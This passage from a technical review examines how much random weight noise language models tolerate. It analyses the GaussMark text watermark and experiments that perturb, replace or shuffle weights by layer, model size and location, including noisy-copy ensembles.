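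Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, provide evidence that involves inputs and outputs together. They trained "lenses", which predict a model's final output distribution from an intermediate activation by multiplying the activation by a learned matrix, then applying the model's own final normalisation and output matrix. In GPT-2 Small, they compared a full-rank lens with one whose matrix could differ from the identity only by a rank-64 update. At the last layer, the rank-64 lens's KL divergence from the model's predictions was within 7% of the full-rank lens's. The rank-64 lens was not simply a compressed copy of the full-rank lens, because cutting the full-rank lens's own update to rank 64 kept only 59% of its squared norm and raised the divergence by 54%.

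Pettyjohn and colleagues conclude that two matrices can be far apart in Frobenius norm and still produce nearly the same predictions. The matrices need to agree only on activations that occur, and only in ways that affect the model's final output. However, training selected the rank-64 matrix for its predictions. When they projected the full-rank update onto a random 64-dimensional subspace, the divergence rose more than tenfold. A random projection also discards more of the update than the best rank-64 approximation does, so direction may not explain the whole difference. Still, the fact that some distant matrices work equally well gives little reason to expect a random change to produce one.

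## A watermark made of noise in one layer

GaussMark puts the argument about random noise to practical use. Its noise must be mild enough to leave the model useful but must change the model's text enough for a statistical test to detect. The trade-off between usefulness and detectability can be calculated.

### The key and the test

The provider of a model with weights $\theta$ first draws a secret key $\xi$, a matrix of independent Gaussian numbers with variance $\sigma^2$, and adds it to one feedforward matrix. The altered model then generates text in the usual way, so the watermark doesn't slow it down. To test a text $y$ written in response to a prompt $x$, the provider goes back to the original model and computes the gradient of the text's log-probability with respect to the chosen matrix. Call this gradient $g$. The test statistic compares it with the key:

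$$\psi = \frac{\langle \xi,\, g\rangle}{\sigma\,\|g\|}$$

Block and colleagues prove that $\psi$ follows a standard normal distribution for any text unrelated to the key. If the text does not depend on the noise $\xi$, neither does its gradient $g$. The inner product $\langle\xi,g\rangle$ is then Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma\|g\|$. Dividing it by $\sigma\|g\|$ gives $\psi$, which has a standard deviation of 1. A provider who flags every text with a score above 2.33 will therefore wrongly flag 1% of unrelated texts.

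This guarantee is exact and requires no assumptions about the model or how people write. It holds even if the provider guesses the wrong prompt, although a wrong prompt makes real watermarks harder to find. The proof requires the gradient to be computed at the original weights, because a gradient computed at $\theta+\xi$ would depend on the key.

The 1% is an average over possible keys, but a provider normally uses one key for many texts. For two unrelated texts, the correlation between their scores equals the cosine between their gradients. If the gradients point in similar directions, a key that wrongly flags one text is likely to flag the other too. Gradients would often be similar in a model that was sensitive to only a few directions.

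### Why watermarked text scores higher

For small noise, the numerator of $\psi$ approximates the text's log-probability under the watermarked model minus its log-probability under the original. The watermarked model tends to generate text that the noise has made more likely, so this difference is positive on average for such text.

A small example shows how slight the changes can be. Suppose a text consists of 1,600 choices between two equally likely words, and a separate weight controls each choice. With $\sigma=0.1$, the noise typically moves each probability by about 2.5 percentage points, say from 50% to 52.5%. Each entry of the gradient is $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$, depending on which word appears. The score is then

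$$\psi = \frac{\sum_i \pm\,\xi_i}{\sigma\sqrt{1600}},$$

with a plus sign wherever the first word appears. For unrelated text the signs have nothing to do with the key, and the score averages zero. For watermarked text they agree with the key slightly more often than not, which gives an average score of 2. With 6,400 choices the average would be 4. No single choice reveals the watermark, but the small biases add up.

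To analyse the power of the test, which is its chance of detecting a real watermark, Block and colleagues use a simplified model called a linear softmax:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\langle\theta,\,\varphi(x,y)\rangle}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\langle\theta,\,\varphi(x,y')\rangle}}$$

Here $\varphi(x,y)$ is a fixed vector of features describing the prompt and the text. The gradient of the log-probability is the text's feature vector minus the average feature vector under the model. Adding the key $\xi$ to the weights multiplies the probability of each text by a factor proportional to $e^{\langle\xi,\varphi(x,y)\rangle}$, which favours texts whose feature vectors align with the key.

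The simplification replaces the transformer, which is not linear in its weights, with its first-order approximation around $\theta$. This is reasonable when the noise changes the outputs only a little. If the approximation is poor, the test may miss watermarks, but its false-positive rate stays correct.

### The chosen settings

Block and colleagues watermarked Phi-3.5-Mini as well as the up-projections of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They chose the layer, matrix and amount of noise for each model by running trials to find settings that did little harm. Among other things, they measured how accuracy on GSM8K mathematics problems varied with the layer and noise level.

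This selection limits what the results show about the theory. In the version published at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Block and colleagues report that GaussMark can work with "essentially no loss in model quality". If all feedforward matrices had low-dimensional structure, we would expect noise in a typical one to be harmless, but the reported result shows only that suitable settings exist for these models.

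Benchmarks can also miss moderate damage. The GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems, so at 80% accuracy the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points for one model and about 1.6 points for the difference between two models, if their errors are independent. A two-point loss could therefore go unnoticed.

Prediction loss is a finer measure because it averages over a very large number of tokens. The rise in Llama's loss from 2.171 to 2.233 corresponds to a 6.4% increase in perplexity on web text, from about 8.8 to 9.3. The watermarked model predicts human text measurably worse, even if the difference is too small to show up in many benchmark scores.

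### How large the noise is

The paper is inconsistent about whether its noise settings, $3\times10^{-4}$ for Llama and $10^{-5}$ for Mistral, are values of $\sigma^2$ or $\sigma$. Its table of settings labels them as variances, $\sigma^2$, but another passage calls $\sigma$ itself the variance. The two readings imply very different amounts of noise relative to the size of the weights. A rough reference for that size is a standard deviation of 0.02, which is commonly used to initialise transformer weights, although trained weights can be larger or smaller.

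| Model and listed value | Noise relative to 0.02 if the value is $\sigma^2$ | Noise relative to 0.02 if the value is $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, $3\times10^{-4}$ | 87% | 1.5% |
| Mistral, $10^{-5}$ | 16% | 0.05% |

The measured loss strongly favours the first reading. If noise of 1.5% raised Llama's loss by 0.062, noise of 10% should raise it by about 2.8, since the expected rise grows with the square of the noise. But in their quantization experiments, Malinovskii and colleagues rounded the weights in all of the model's large matrices to 3.25 bits, which causes an average error of at least 10% if the weights are roughly Gaussian. The model still had a perplexity of 6.39, which corresponds to a total loss of only 1.85. An error of 10% in one matrix could hardly raise the loss by more than that.

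Rounding is a second reason for Mistral. Developers usually distribute these models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose values near 0.01 are about $6\times10^{-5}$ apart. Noise with a standard deviation of $10^{-5}$ would almost never move a weight of that size to the next value, so storing the weights in this format would erase most of the watermark.

On the more plausible reading, Llama's noise is nearly as large as typical starting weights. Noise of this size is minor only in its effect on the whole model, although the abstract describes the method's motivation as "minor additive corruptions" to the weights. For an input of average alignment with the matrix, the error in the matrix's output would be almost as large as the output itself. The loss rises by only 0.062, probably in large part because the noise affects one matrix in one layer, while the residual connection carries everything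 else past it.

### Detectability requires a change in the output

If the noise had no effect on the model's output distribution, nobody could detect the watermark. The linear-softmax model makes this precise. Averaged over text from the watermarked model, the numerator of $\psi$ is exactly the sum of two KL divergences:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta+\xi}}\langle\xi,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\rangle = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\theta+\xi}\,\|\,p_\theta) + \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\theta+\xi})$$

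Both terms are zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For small noise they are nearly equal, so the numerator averages about $2\,\mathrm{KL}$. By the Fisher-trace formula, the squared denominator also averages about $2\,\mathrm{KL}$. If the length of the gradient doesn't vary much from text to text, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[\psi] \approx \frac{2\,\mathrm{KL}}{\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}} = \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}},$$

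where KL is the divergence for the whole text. This is a calculation from the approximations in the paper, not a result that Block and colleagues measured. The example with two-word choices agrees with it. Each choice contributes an average divergence of about $\sigma^2/8$, so 1,600 choices give 2 nats (units of natural logarithm) and an expected score of $\sqrt{4}=2$.

The formula gives a price for detection. The score of watermarked text varies from text to text with a standard deviation of about 1. To catch 90% of watermarked texts while wrongly flagging 1% of others, the average score must be about $2.33+1.28=3.61$. This requires a divergence of 6.5 nats per text. The divergence adds up over tokens, so longer texts need less change per token:

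| Length of text | Divergence needed per token | Rise in perplexity if the loss rises equally |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.130 nats | 13.9% |
| 200 tokens | 0.033 nats | 3.3% |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.0065 nats | 0.65% |

By a general result of information theory, any detector, however well designed, needs an average divergence of at least 3.8 nats per text to achieve the same two rates on watermarked and ordinary text from the model.

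If Llama's divergence per token equals the measured rise in loss, 0.062, the expected score would be about 3.5 for 100 tokens, 5.0 for 200 and 11.1 for 1,000. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test would catch about 88% of watermarked texts of 100 tokens. These figures are rough because the loss was measured on web text, while the test would be run on text the model generates. When the model is nearly certain of the next word, as in many steps of a calculation, the noise leaves little trace in the text.

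Changing the output distribution doesn't necessarily make the text worse. If the noise makes a model write "large" slightly more often than "big", the test can use that preference and no reader will mind. The noise does raise Llama's loss on human text, which is a real drawback, but most people would judge the model by its answers, and many different answers can be equally good. The noise can therefore leave quality nearly unchanged even though it affects what the model writes.

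### Low-dimensional sensitivity would weaken the watermark

The same calculation shows that GaussMark conflicts with one version of the low-dimensional premise, in which all gradients lie in the same $q$-dimensional subspace of weight space. The score is the component of $\xi/\sigma$ along the text's gradient. The part of $\xi/\sigma$ in that subspace has length about $\sqrt q$, so no text could score much higher than that, however long it was.

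If the model is equally sensitive in all $q$ directions, the earlier formula becomes approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[\psi] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{KL}}{1+2\,\mathrm{KL}/q}}.$$

With the divergence assumed above for 1,000 tokens from Llama, the expected score would be 3.0 for 10 sensitive directions, 7.4 for 100 and 11.1 for 10,000. With few sensitive directions, the watermark's strength would also vary greatly from key to key, because some keys would produce noise with almost no component along those directions.

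GaussMark therefore works best when a model responds to changes in very many directions of weight space. The weight matrix could still be low-rank, because the singular values of the weights are distinct from the directions of the gradients. But sensitivity to only a few directions, which the noise mostly misses, cannot explain the method's success, because noise that missed those directions would leave no watermark.

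### Shielding the strongest components

Block and colleagues test the low-dimensional premise more directly with a variant of GaussMark that adds noise only outside the top components. If the useful signal occupies a few dozen components, leaving those unchanged should prevent most of the damage.

One set of trials added noise with a variance of $3\times10^{-4}$ to the down-projection matrix in layer 31 of Phi-3.5-Mini. This matrix has 3,072 components. Without shielding, the model solved 76.95% of the GSM8K problems. Shielding 64 components raised accuracy only to 77.94%, while shielding 1,024 raised it to 84.61%.

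Shielding also reduces the total noise, which would help even if the top components were no more important than others. Unshielded noise with a variance of $10^{-4}$, a third as much, gave an accuracy of 83.32%. The last column of the table estimates the effect of weaker noise alone from this result, assuming that accuracy falls linearly as the variance rises and that shielding keeps the noise out of both the input and the output directions of the top components.

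| Components shielded | Problems solved, of 1,319 | Accuracy | Noise energy remaining | Accuracy expected from weaker noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,015 | 76.95% | 100% | 76.95% |
| 64 | 1,028 | 77.94% | 97% | 77.2% |
| 512 | 1,062 | 80.52% | 78% | 79.0% |
| 1,024 | 1,116 | 84.61% | 58% | 80.9% |

On these assumptions, about four of the 7.7 points gained by shielding 1,024 components come from having less noise. The remaining 3.7 points are roughly three times the sampling error, which suggests that the top third of the components matters more than average. But a different draw of the noise could change the result, and the sampling error does not include that variation.

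The estimate also depends on where the noise goes. If it is excluded only where a top input direction meets a top output direction, 96% of it remains, and protecting important components would explain nearly all of the gain. If it is restricted to the input and output directions of the 2,048 weaker components, only 17% remains. The straight line would then predict an accuracy of 84.9%, so the reduction in noise could explain the whole gain.

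In all of these cases, the benefit comes from many components. The first 64 add 13 correct answers, which is within the sampling error, the next 448 add 34, and the next 512 add 54. A signal confined to a few dozen strong components should have produced most of the gain in the first 64. For this matrix and this task, hundreds of directions, and perhaps more than a thousand, seem to need protection.

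Higher accuracy does not by itself make the shielded version a better watermark, because removing noise also makes the watermark harder to detect. A fair comparison would match the shielded and unshielded versions for detectability and then compare their accuracy. If weaker unshielded noise gave the same accuracy and detection rate, shielding would add complexity for no benefit.

When Block and colleagues instead deleted the bottom components before adding the noise, the model did very badly on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to open-ended instructions. Deletion removes whatever those components contributed, while adding noise leaves them in place. This fits Staats and colleagues' finding that weak components of feedforward matrices can be important for predicting text. It is also evidence against treating the bottom of the spectrum as unused space where a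 watermark can go without harming the model.

### Later comparisons

Two later projects compared GaussMark with alternatives, and both found alternatives that better balanced quality and detectability. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) adapted GaussMark to LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which starts from a sequence of blanks and can fill them in any order. For the same loss of quality, GaussMark was harder to detect than the watermark the paper proposed.

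Their method belongs to a family called Red-Green watermarks. A secret rule uses the surrounding tokens to divide the vocabulary into green and red tokens, the model slightly favours green ones, and the detector counts them. Gloaguen and colleagues choose the new token probabilities $q_t$ at each position $t$ to make the expected share of green tokens as large as possible, subject to

$$\mathrm{KL}(q_t, p_t)\le\varepsilon,$$

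where $p_t$ are the model's original probabilities. They thus set a limit on the change in the output directly. GaussMark controls only the size of the noise in the weights, and the resulting change in the output depends on the model, the layer and the text.

GaussMark might do better in a comparison on an ordinary language model. It needs the gradient of a text's log-probability, and an ordinary model gives the text's probability as the product of the probabilities of successive tokens. A diffusion model can produce the same text in many orders, so the text's log-probability is harder to compute and a detector has to approximate it. Gloaguen and colleagues were also testing GaussMark as a competitor to their own method.

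*MarkTune* (2025) is more informative about the noise itself because it keeps GaussMark's test statistic but replaces the random noise with training. It fine-tunes the model on text that the model generates, rewarding high scores on the test. A second objective protects quality by keeping either the model's loss on human text low or its predictions close to those of a stronger model from the same family. Across several models and datasets, MarkTune gave better quality than GaussMark at the same level of detectability, and its results came close to those of watermarks that intervene during generation.

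The improvement suggests that some of the damage from random noise is unnecessary. Isotropic noise changes both harmless word choices and important predictions, whereas training can favour changes that raise the score without making the text worse. If random noise left nearly everything useful in the matrix intact, as the orthogonality argument implies, *MarkTune* could have improved little on it.

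## How much random noise models tolerate, by layer, size and place

GaussMark's results come from layers that Block and colleagues picked because noise did little harm there. Testing whether models tolerate noise in general requires perturbing layers that weren't chosen for their tolerance, and perturbing many layers at once.

### New values for one matrix

The most systematic comparison of layers replaces weights instead of adding noise to them. In *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models*, Aizpurua, Singh and Orús (2026) first divided each matrix's weights into groups of similar value (32 groups in the matrix they studied most) and replaced every weight with its group's average. This alone raised the perplexity of Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct on Wikipedia text only slightly, from 8.64 to 9.08.

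They then kept every weight in its group but gave each group in one matrix a new value, drawn at random from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the original weights. In one version, they assigned the new values to the groups in arbitrary order. In another, which they call "rank-preserving", they matched the order of the new values to that of the old ones, so the group with the largest weights received the largest new value. "Rank" here means the order of the weight values, not the rank of the matrix.

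The table gives the perplexity after changing one feedforward matrix in an early layer (layer 1), a middle layer (layer 10) or a late layer (layer 26, 28 or 30, depending on the model):

| Model | New values | Before | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | unsorted | 9.08 | 2,260 | 9.76 | 47.30 |
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | sorted | 9.08 | 11.30 | 9.17 | 10.00 |
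| Compressed Llama 3B | unsorted | 12.32 | 28,315 | 13.22 | 293.7 |
| Compressed Llama 3B | sorted | 12.32 | 102.6 | 12.47 | 13.35 |
| SmolLM2-135M | unsorted | 27.52 | 42.60 | 43.92 | 69.98 |
| SmolLM2-135M | sorted | 27.52 | 28.49 | 28.35 | 39.40 |

Both Llama models were by far the most fragile in the early layer and the most tolerant in the middle. SmolLM2, a much smaller model, was most fragile in the late layer. Only one layer was tested at each depth, so these figures cannot show where the tolerant region begins and ends. The results also depend on which random values are drawn. Aizpurua and colleagues report both 13.22 and 20.98 for what appears to be the same unsorted change to the middle layer of the compressed Llama.

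The type of matrix mattered less than the depth of the layer. In layer 10 of Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, unsorted values raised perplexity from 9.08 to 9.76 in the gate projection, 9.79 in the up projection and 9.99 in the down projection. In the four attention matrices, they raised it to between 9.77 and 10.42.

Aizpurua and colleagues conclude that the order of the weights matters more than their exact values. The angles between the matrices make this result less surprising. The lengths and distances they report for Llama's layer 10 imply that the sorted matrix has a cosine of about 0.93 with the original, and the unsorted matrix about 0.1. The sorted matrix therefore keeps most of the original, while the unsorted one resembles the original with heavy noise added.

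Even the unsorted version differs from independent noise in one respect that could matter in early layers. It uses only 32 random numbers, so thousands or millions of weights move together, and the average of all weights can shift. Adding the same number $b$ to every weight changes each output by

$$b\sum_j x_j,$$

where $x_j$ are the entries of the input. All outputs move by the same amount, in the same direction. As a matrix, this change has a single component. At one point Aizpurua and colleagues shifted all weights in Llama's layer-10 gate-projection by about −0.0073, which is half the standard deviation of those weights. The corresponding component has a strength of 56. Independent noise with the same Frobenius norm would have a largest singular value of about 1.3.

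That shift raised perplexity only from 9.08 to 9.13 in layer 10, but a shift of the same kind in layer 1 raised it to 117, even though it preserved the order and variance of the weights. Early layers may therefore be fragile partly because they are sensitive to coordinated changes, which independent zero-mean noise largely avoids. Aizpurua and colleagues attribute the difference between layers to the residual connections, which carry a disturbance in an early layer through every later block, where it can grow. To test this, they applied the same shift to each layer of SmolLM2 in turn. The final activations had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the originals when the shift was in layer 0, and above 0.99 when it was in any other layer. The similarity varied much less across layers in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, with a minimum of 0.94.

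They also dispute that the distance between the new and original weights predicts the damage. Their own example is weak because it compares a moderate loss with a collapse, and the collapse also involved the larger change. Other figures in the same study are stronger evidence. In the middle layer of the compressed Llama, unsorted random values moved the weights by 3.10 times their original length and gave a perplexity of 20.98, while permuting the original 32 values among the groups moved the weights by only 1.99 times their original length but gave a perplexity of 460.

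### A matrix with nothing learned left in it

In the experiment closest to pure noise, Aizpurua and colleagues randomly shuffled the entries of the gate-projection matrix in layer 10 of four models. Shuffling preserves the histogram of values, including its mean and variance, but otherwise makes the matrix random. The shuffled matrix has a cosine similarity close to zero with the original, and the norm of the change is about 1.4 times that of the original matrix.

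| Model | Perplexity before | After shuffling one gate-projection | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.08 | 9.82 | 8% |
| Compressed Llama 3B | 12.32 | 13.37 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 11.83 | 14.69 | 24% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 27.52 | 43.02 | 56% |

In the larger Llama, shuffling this matrix destroyed everything training had put into it and raised perplexity by 8%. No low-dimensional signal survives such a shuffle, so such a signal cannot explain the model's tolerance. The rest of the network evidently makes up for most of the loss.

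If losing a whole matrix can raise perplexity by only 8%, a rise of a few per cent after adding weaker noise does not show that the matrix still works. GaussMark's noise in Llama, for example, has about one and a half times the variance of the weights in this gate-projection, and it raised perplexity on web text by 6.4%. The two figures come from different matrices and texts, but they are close enough that the noise may have masked much of what its matrix had learned.

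Perplexity also understates the damage. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the simplified Llama scored 68.2%. With unsorted random values in the layer-10 gate projection, it scored 61.0%, although perplexity rose by only 7%. With the sorted values, it scored 66.6%.

### Noise in every feedforward layer

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, studied how to make models forget hazardous knowledge. As a control, to see what an untargeted change does, they added independent Gaussian noise to all feedforward weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They left the attention layers alone and used a single random seed. The distance they report between the original and noisy models implies that the noise changed about 10.2 billion weights.

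| Noise $\sigma$ | Questions on cybersecurity (WMDP-cyber) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.3% | 78.8% |
| 0.002 | 58.2% | 77.8% |
| 0.004 | 56.2% | 74.0% |

Accuracy hardly changed at the lower noise level, but at the higher level the model lost 4.8 points on MMLU. The benchmark has about 14,000 questions, so sampling error accounts for very little of that drop. Doubling the noise made the drop in MMLU accuracy 4.8 times as large, close to the factor of four that the expected-loss formula would give if accuracy fell in proportion to the rise in loss. Two points are too few to confirm a curve, but the pattern suggests that the effect at $\sigma=0.002$ was mild because the noise was small, and there is no sign of a range in which noise has no effect.

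Chen, Hsieh and colleagues do not give the size of Qwen's weights. If the weights have a standard deviation of about 0.02, the two noise levels are 10% and 20% of it. Relative to the weights, this is far less noise than GaussMark adds to Llama, but Chen, Hsieh and colleagues add it to every feedforward layer.

Larger changes add up quickly over several layers. Aizpurua and colleagues replaced the weights of one whole block after another with sorted random values, starting with the last block. After two blocks, perplexity in all three models was more than 100,000 times its starting value. When they rescaled and shifted the random values to restore each matrix's original mean and variance, the collapse came much later. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct stayed within 1.6 times its starting perplexity until they had changed 56% of the blocks. SmolLM2 reached five times its starting perplexity after a third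 of the blocks and collapsed after two thirds. Small independent noise leaves a matrix's mean almost unchanged and increases its variance only slightly, so it avoids most of the drift that caused the early collapse.

### Noise in the whole model

If noise were neutral, every noisy copy of a model would do about equally well. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found large differences between copies, and many copies that did better than the original. They added Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.005$ to all the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and measured what they call the solution density,

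$$\delta(m) = \Pr\bigl[s(\theta+\epsilon)\ \ge\ s(\theta)+m\bigr],$$

where $s$ is the score on a task and $m$ a required improvement. With $m=0$, it is the share of noisy copies that do at least as well as the original. They tested 500 copies of each model on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target:

| Task | Density at 0.5 billion parameters | Density at 32 billion parameters |
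|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0% | 64% |
| Countdown | 8% | 60% |

The density and the share of copies that improved by a fixed margin, such as five points, both grew steadily with model size. Noise at this level lowered the smallest model's GSM8K score in every draw, but it raised the largest model's score or left it unchanged in more than half.

If noise changed individual answers without making them better or worse on average, slightly more than half of all copies would match or beat the original, since ties count. The largest model's density of 64% is only modestly higher, so it shows that typical noise at this level does not hurt the model on these two tasks and is somewhat more likely to improve its results than worsen them.

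The comparison across sizes is incomplete because the same $\sigma$ can be large relative to one model's weights and small relative to another's. In the layer-10 gate projections that Aizpurua and colleagues measured, the weights have a standard deviation of about 0.014 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.18 in SmolLM2. Noise with $\sigma=0.005$ would be 35% of the first and 3% of the second. Gan and Isola do not report weight sizes, so it is unknown whether small Qwen models also have larger weights. If they do, they were more fragile even though the noise was weaker relative to their weights, and the effect of size is stronger than the densities suggest.

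The comparison below covers experiments with independent noise and with shuffled weights. Where the size of the weights is unknown, the relative size of the change is calculated using an assumed standard deviation of 0.02.

| Experiment | Model | Weights changed | Change relative to weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aizpurua and colleagues | Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | one gate-projection | 140% | perplexity 9.08 to 9.82 |
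| Aizpurua and colleagues | SmolLM2-135M | one gate-projection | 140% | perplexity 27.52 to 43.02 |
| Chen, Hsieh and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | all feedforward matrices | about 10% | MMLU 78.8% to 77.8% |
| Chen, Hsieh and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | all feedforward matrices | about 20% | MMLU 78.8% to 74.0% |
| Gan and Isola | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | all weights | about 25% | no copy matches the original on GSM8K |
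| Gan and Isola | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | all weights | about 25% | 64% of copies match or beat it on GSM8K |

The difference in tasks may explain why the last row seems to conflict with the MMLU loss at 20%, even though both concern large Qwen2.5 models. GSM8K scores depend partly on whether the model writes its answer in the expected format, and noise can improve that formatting. MMLU draws on knowledge from many fields.

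### Specialists, or chance

Gan and Isola argue that the noisy copies are specialists, better than the original at some tasks and worse at others. They evaluated 500 copies on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry. For each task they ranked the copies, and they then computed the correlation $C_{jk}$ between the rankings for every pair of tasks. Their measure of diversity for $M$ tasks is

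$$\mathcal{D} = 1-\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{j\neq k} C_{jk}.$$

It is zero when all tasks rank the copies identically and about one when the rankings are unrelated. It rose with model size.

The rankings would also be unrelated if the copies did not differ and their scores varied by chance. In a small model, noise damages some copies badly, and those copies do badly on everything, so the rankings agree. In a large model with little damage, chance could dominate and push $\mathcal{D}$ towards one. A rising $\mathcal{D}$ therefore does not by itself show that there are specialists.

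Better evidence comes from a method that exploits the differences, called RandOpt:

1. Make several thousand noisy copies of a model.
2. Score each on 200 training examples of a task.
3. Keep the best 50.
4. On new questions, let these 50 copies vote, and return the most frequent answer.

Some differences between copies carry over from one set of questions to another. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, even the single best copy, chosen on 200 examples, did substantially better than the original on new questions in four mathematics tasks. If the differences were only chance, choosing a copy this way would not have helped.

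With 50 voters, the method mostly matched or beat established training methods that used the same amount of computation, although those methods usually give a single answer without a vote. It did not help GPT-2, which has about 0.1 billion parameters, and it failed on untrained models.

Many of the gains come from correcting the format of answers. Gan and Isola broke down the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, where the vote reached 86.7% accuracy. On 19.0% of the questions, the original model had found the right number but written it in a format that the checker rejected. On another 12.3%, the original model had the wrong number and the vote had the right one. Some of the latter gains may come from voting itself, which improves answers even when all the voters are the same model.

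A much smaller experiment suggests that noise brings out alternatives a network has learned from varied data. Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue curves, then tested 1,000 noisy copies on a straight line. When the network had trained on many types of curve, the copies continued the line in many different ways, and the best few followed it closely. When it had trained only on straight lines, it was already nearly perfect and noise could not improve it. Without training, noise hardly changed the shape of the predictions.

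### The same gains with untouched weights

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then showed that they do not require noise in the weights. They left the model as it was and added noise to the logits. Each voter $i$ receives one random number per token in the vocabulary, and keeps these numbers for all positions and all questions:

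$$\ell_i = \ell + \sigma\epsilon_i.$$

This multiplies the relative probability of each token by a fixed factor, so one voter might slightly favour "so" and another "therefore". Selection and voting then work as in RandOpt.

The results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on 300 competition mathematics problems from the MATH-500 set were:

| Method | Candidates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one answer | – | 63.3% |
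| Average of the noisy models' weights | 1,000 | 62.0% |
| Weight noise, 50 selected voters | 1,000 | 74.7% |
| Weight noise, 50 selected voters | 5,000 | 80.7% |
| Ordinary random sampling, majority vote | – | 77.7% |
| Logit noise, 50 selected voters | 1,000 | 81.3% |

With equal numbers of candidates, logit noise beat weight noise by 6.6 points. With five times as many candidates, weight noise came within two problems of logit noise. Across 28 combinations of model and task with 5,000 candidates each, Dufour and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in 22, while logit noise was better in three and worse in three. Overall, the two do about equally well, which undermines the claim that the gains reveal experts hidden near the original weights.

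Ordinary sampling with a majority vote accounts for most of the gain in the table, without any selection. Selection matters more for weak models. On Countdown with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, voting over ordinary samples reached at most 34.3%, against 37.4% with weight noise. Selection only works if each noisy model keeps the same noise from token to token, because a model that draws new noise for every token has no fixed behavior to test in advance.

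On Countdown, noise in all weights raised OLMo's accuracy from 66.6% to 90.8%, and noise in any single block recovered much of that gain. Within the first block, noise in a single input matrix of the feedforward layer recovered 96% to 99% of it. Noise in one feedforward matrix therefore changes the model's answers enough for a vote among 50 noisy copies to improve accuracy.

Dufour and colleagues explain the similarity between the two kinds of noise with a first-order approximation. Noise $\sigma\epsilon$ in the weights shifts the logits by about $\sigma J(x)\epsilon$, where $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. At $\sigma=0.001$, the level in their experiments, this approximation reproduced 89.7% of the changes in OLMo's preferred next token. The figure fell to 75.9% at 0.002, 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006.

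The density measurements used $\sigma=0.005$. If the Qwen models behave like OLMo, weight noise of that size is already too large to approximate as a simple shift of the logits. Dufour and colleagues also tested no language model above 7 billion parameters, while the highest densities occur at 32 billion. They accept that useful structure may exist near the weights, and claim only that the gains do not depend on it.

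Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) give a third account in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*. They trained one constant vector per layer, added it to the activations at every position for every input, and compared this method with LoRA. Average accuracy over 18 language models and 17 tasks was 74.6% with the constant vectors, 74.5% with LoRA and 62.0% for the original models. They conclude that models already have the abilities these tasks need, and that adding constant vectors is enough to bring them out. They think this also explains why random noise can produce good copies.

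There is a plausible link between noise and a constant push. Let $\mu$ be the average input to a matrix and $z$ a particular input. Noise $E$ in the matrix then adds

$$Ez = E\mu + E(z-\mu)$$

to the output. The term $E\mu$ is the same for every input, and it dominates if the inputs share a large common part. Gröger and colleagues found something like this for LoRA updates with random weights. On the 17 tasks, the change that such an update caused for a given input had an average cosine of 0.84 with the average change over all inputs. Random weight changes would then act largely as fixed biases inside the network, much as the logit noise acts as a fixed bias at its output.

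The random updates had a cosine of only 0.06 with the constant vectors that training found, so most of them were almost at right angles to those vectors. The gain from a trained vector therefore doesn't explain how much a random one can achieve, though a few random updates may happen to help, especially where the problem is the format of the answer.

### Redundancy between layers

Large models' tolerance for noise may depend more on the whole network than on any one matrix. Because of the residual connections, a damaged block can do only limited harm if other blocks supply similar information or correct the error. The shuffled gate-projection result supports this explanation, as does the finding by Sharma and colleagues that deleting a whole feedforward layer sometimes improved accuracy on a task.

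Adding noise to a layer can do more harm than deleting it, so a layer that the model can do without is not necessarily safe to change heavily. A noisy layer adds errors to the residual stream that carry into later layers, whereas a deleted layer adds nothing. Unsorted values in one late matrix raised the perplexity of Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct from 9.08 to 47.30, although the same change in the middle of the network had almost no effect.

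If layers are redundant and can stand in for each other, damaging many at once should reduce performance by more than the sum of the separate losses, because the layers that would compensate are damaged too. Quantization experiments by Malinovskii and colleagues found no such excess for moderate errors, and the total loss was the sum of the losses from the individual matrices. The size of the noise and the model's sensitivity therefore seem enough to explain tolerance to small noise, without substitution between layers. Substitution becomes important when a change destroys most of what a matrix does.

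### Single critical weights

Aizpurua and colleagues cite work that identified individual "superweights" and found that removing just one can ruin a model. The known superweights are in down-projections. Removing one changes a single entry of the matrix, so it is a rank-one change.

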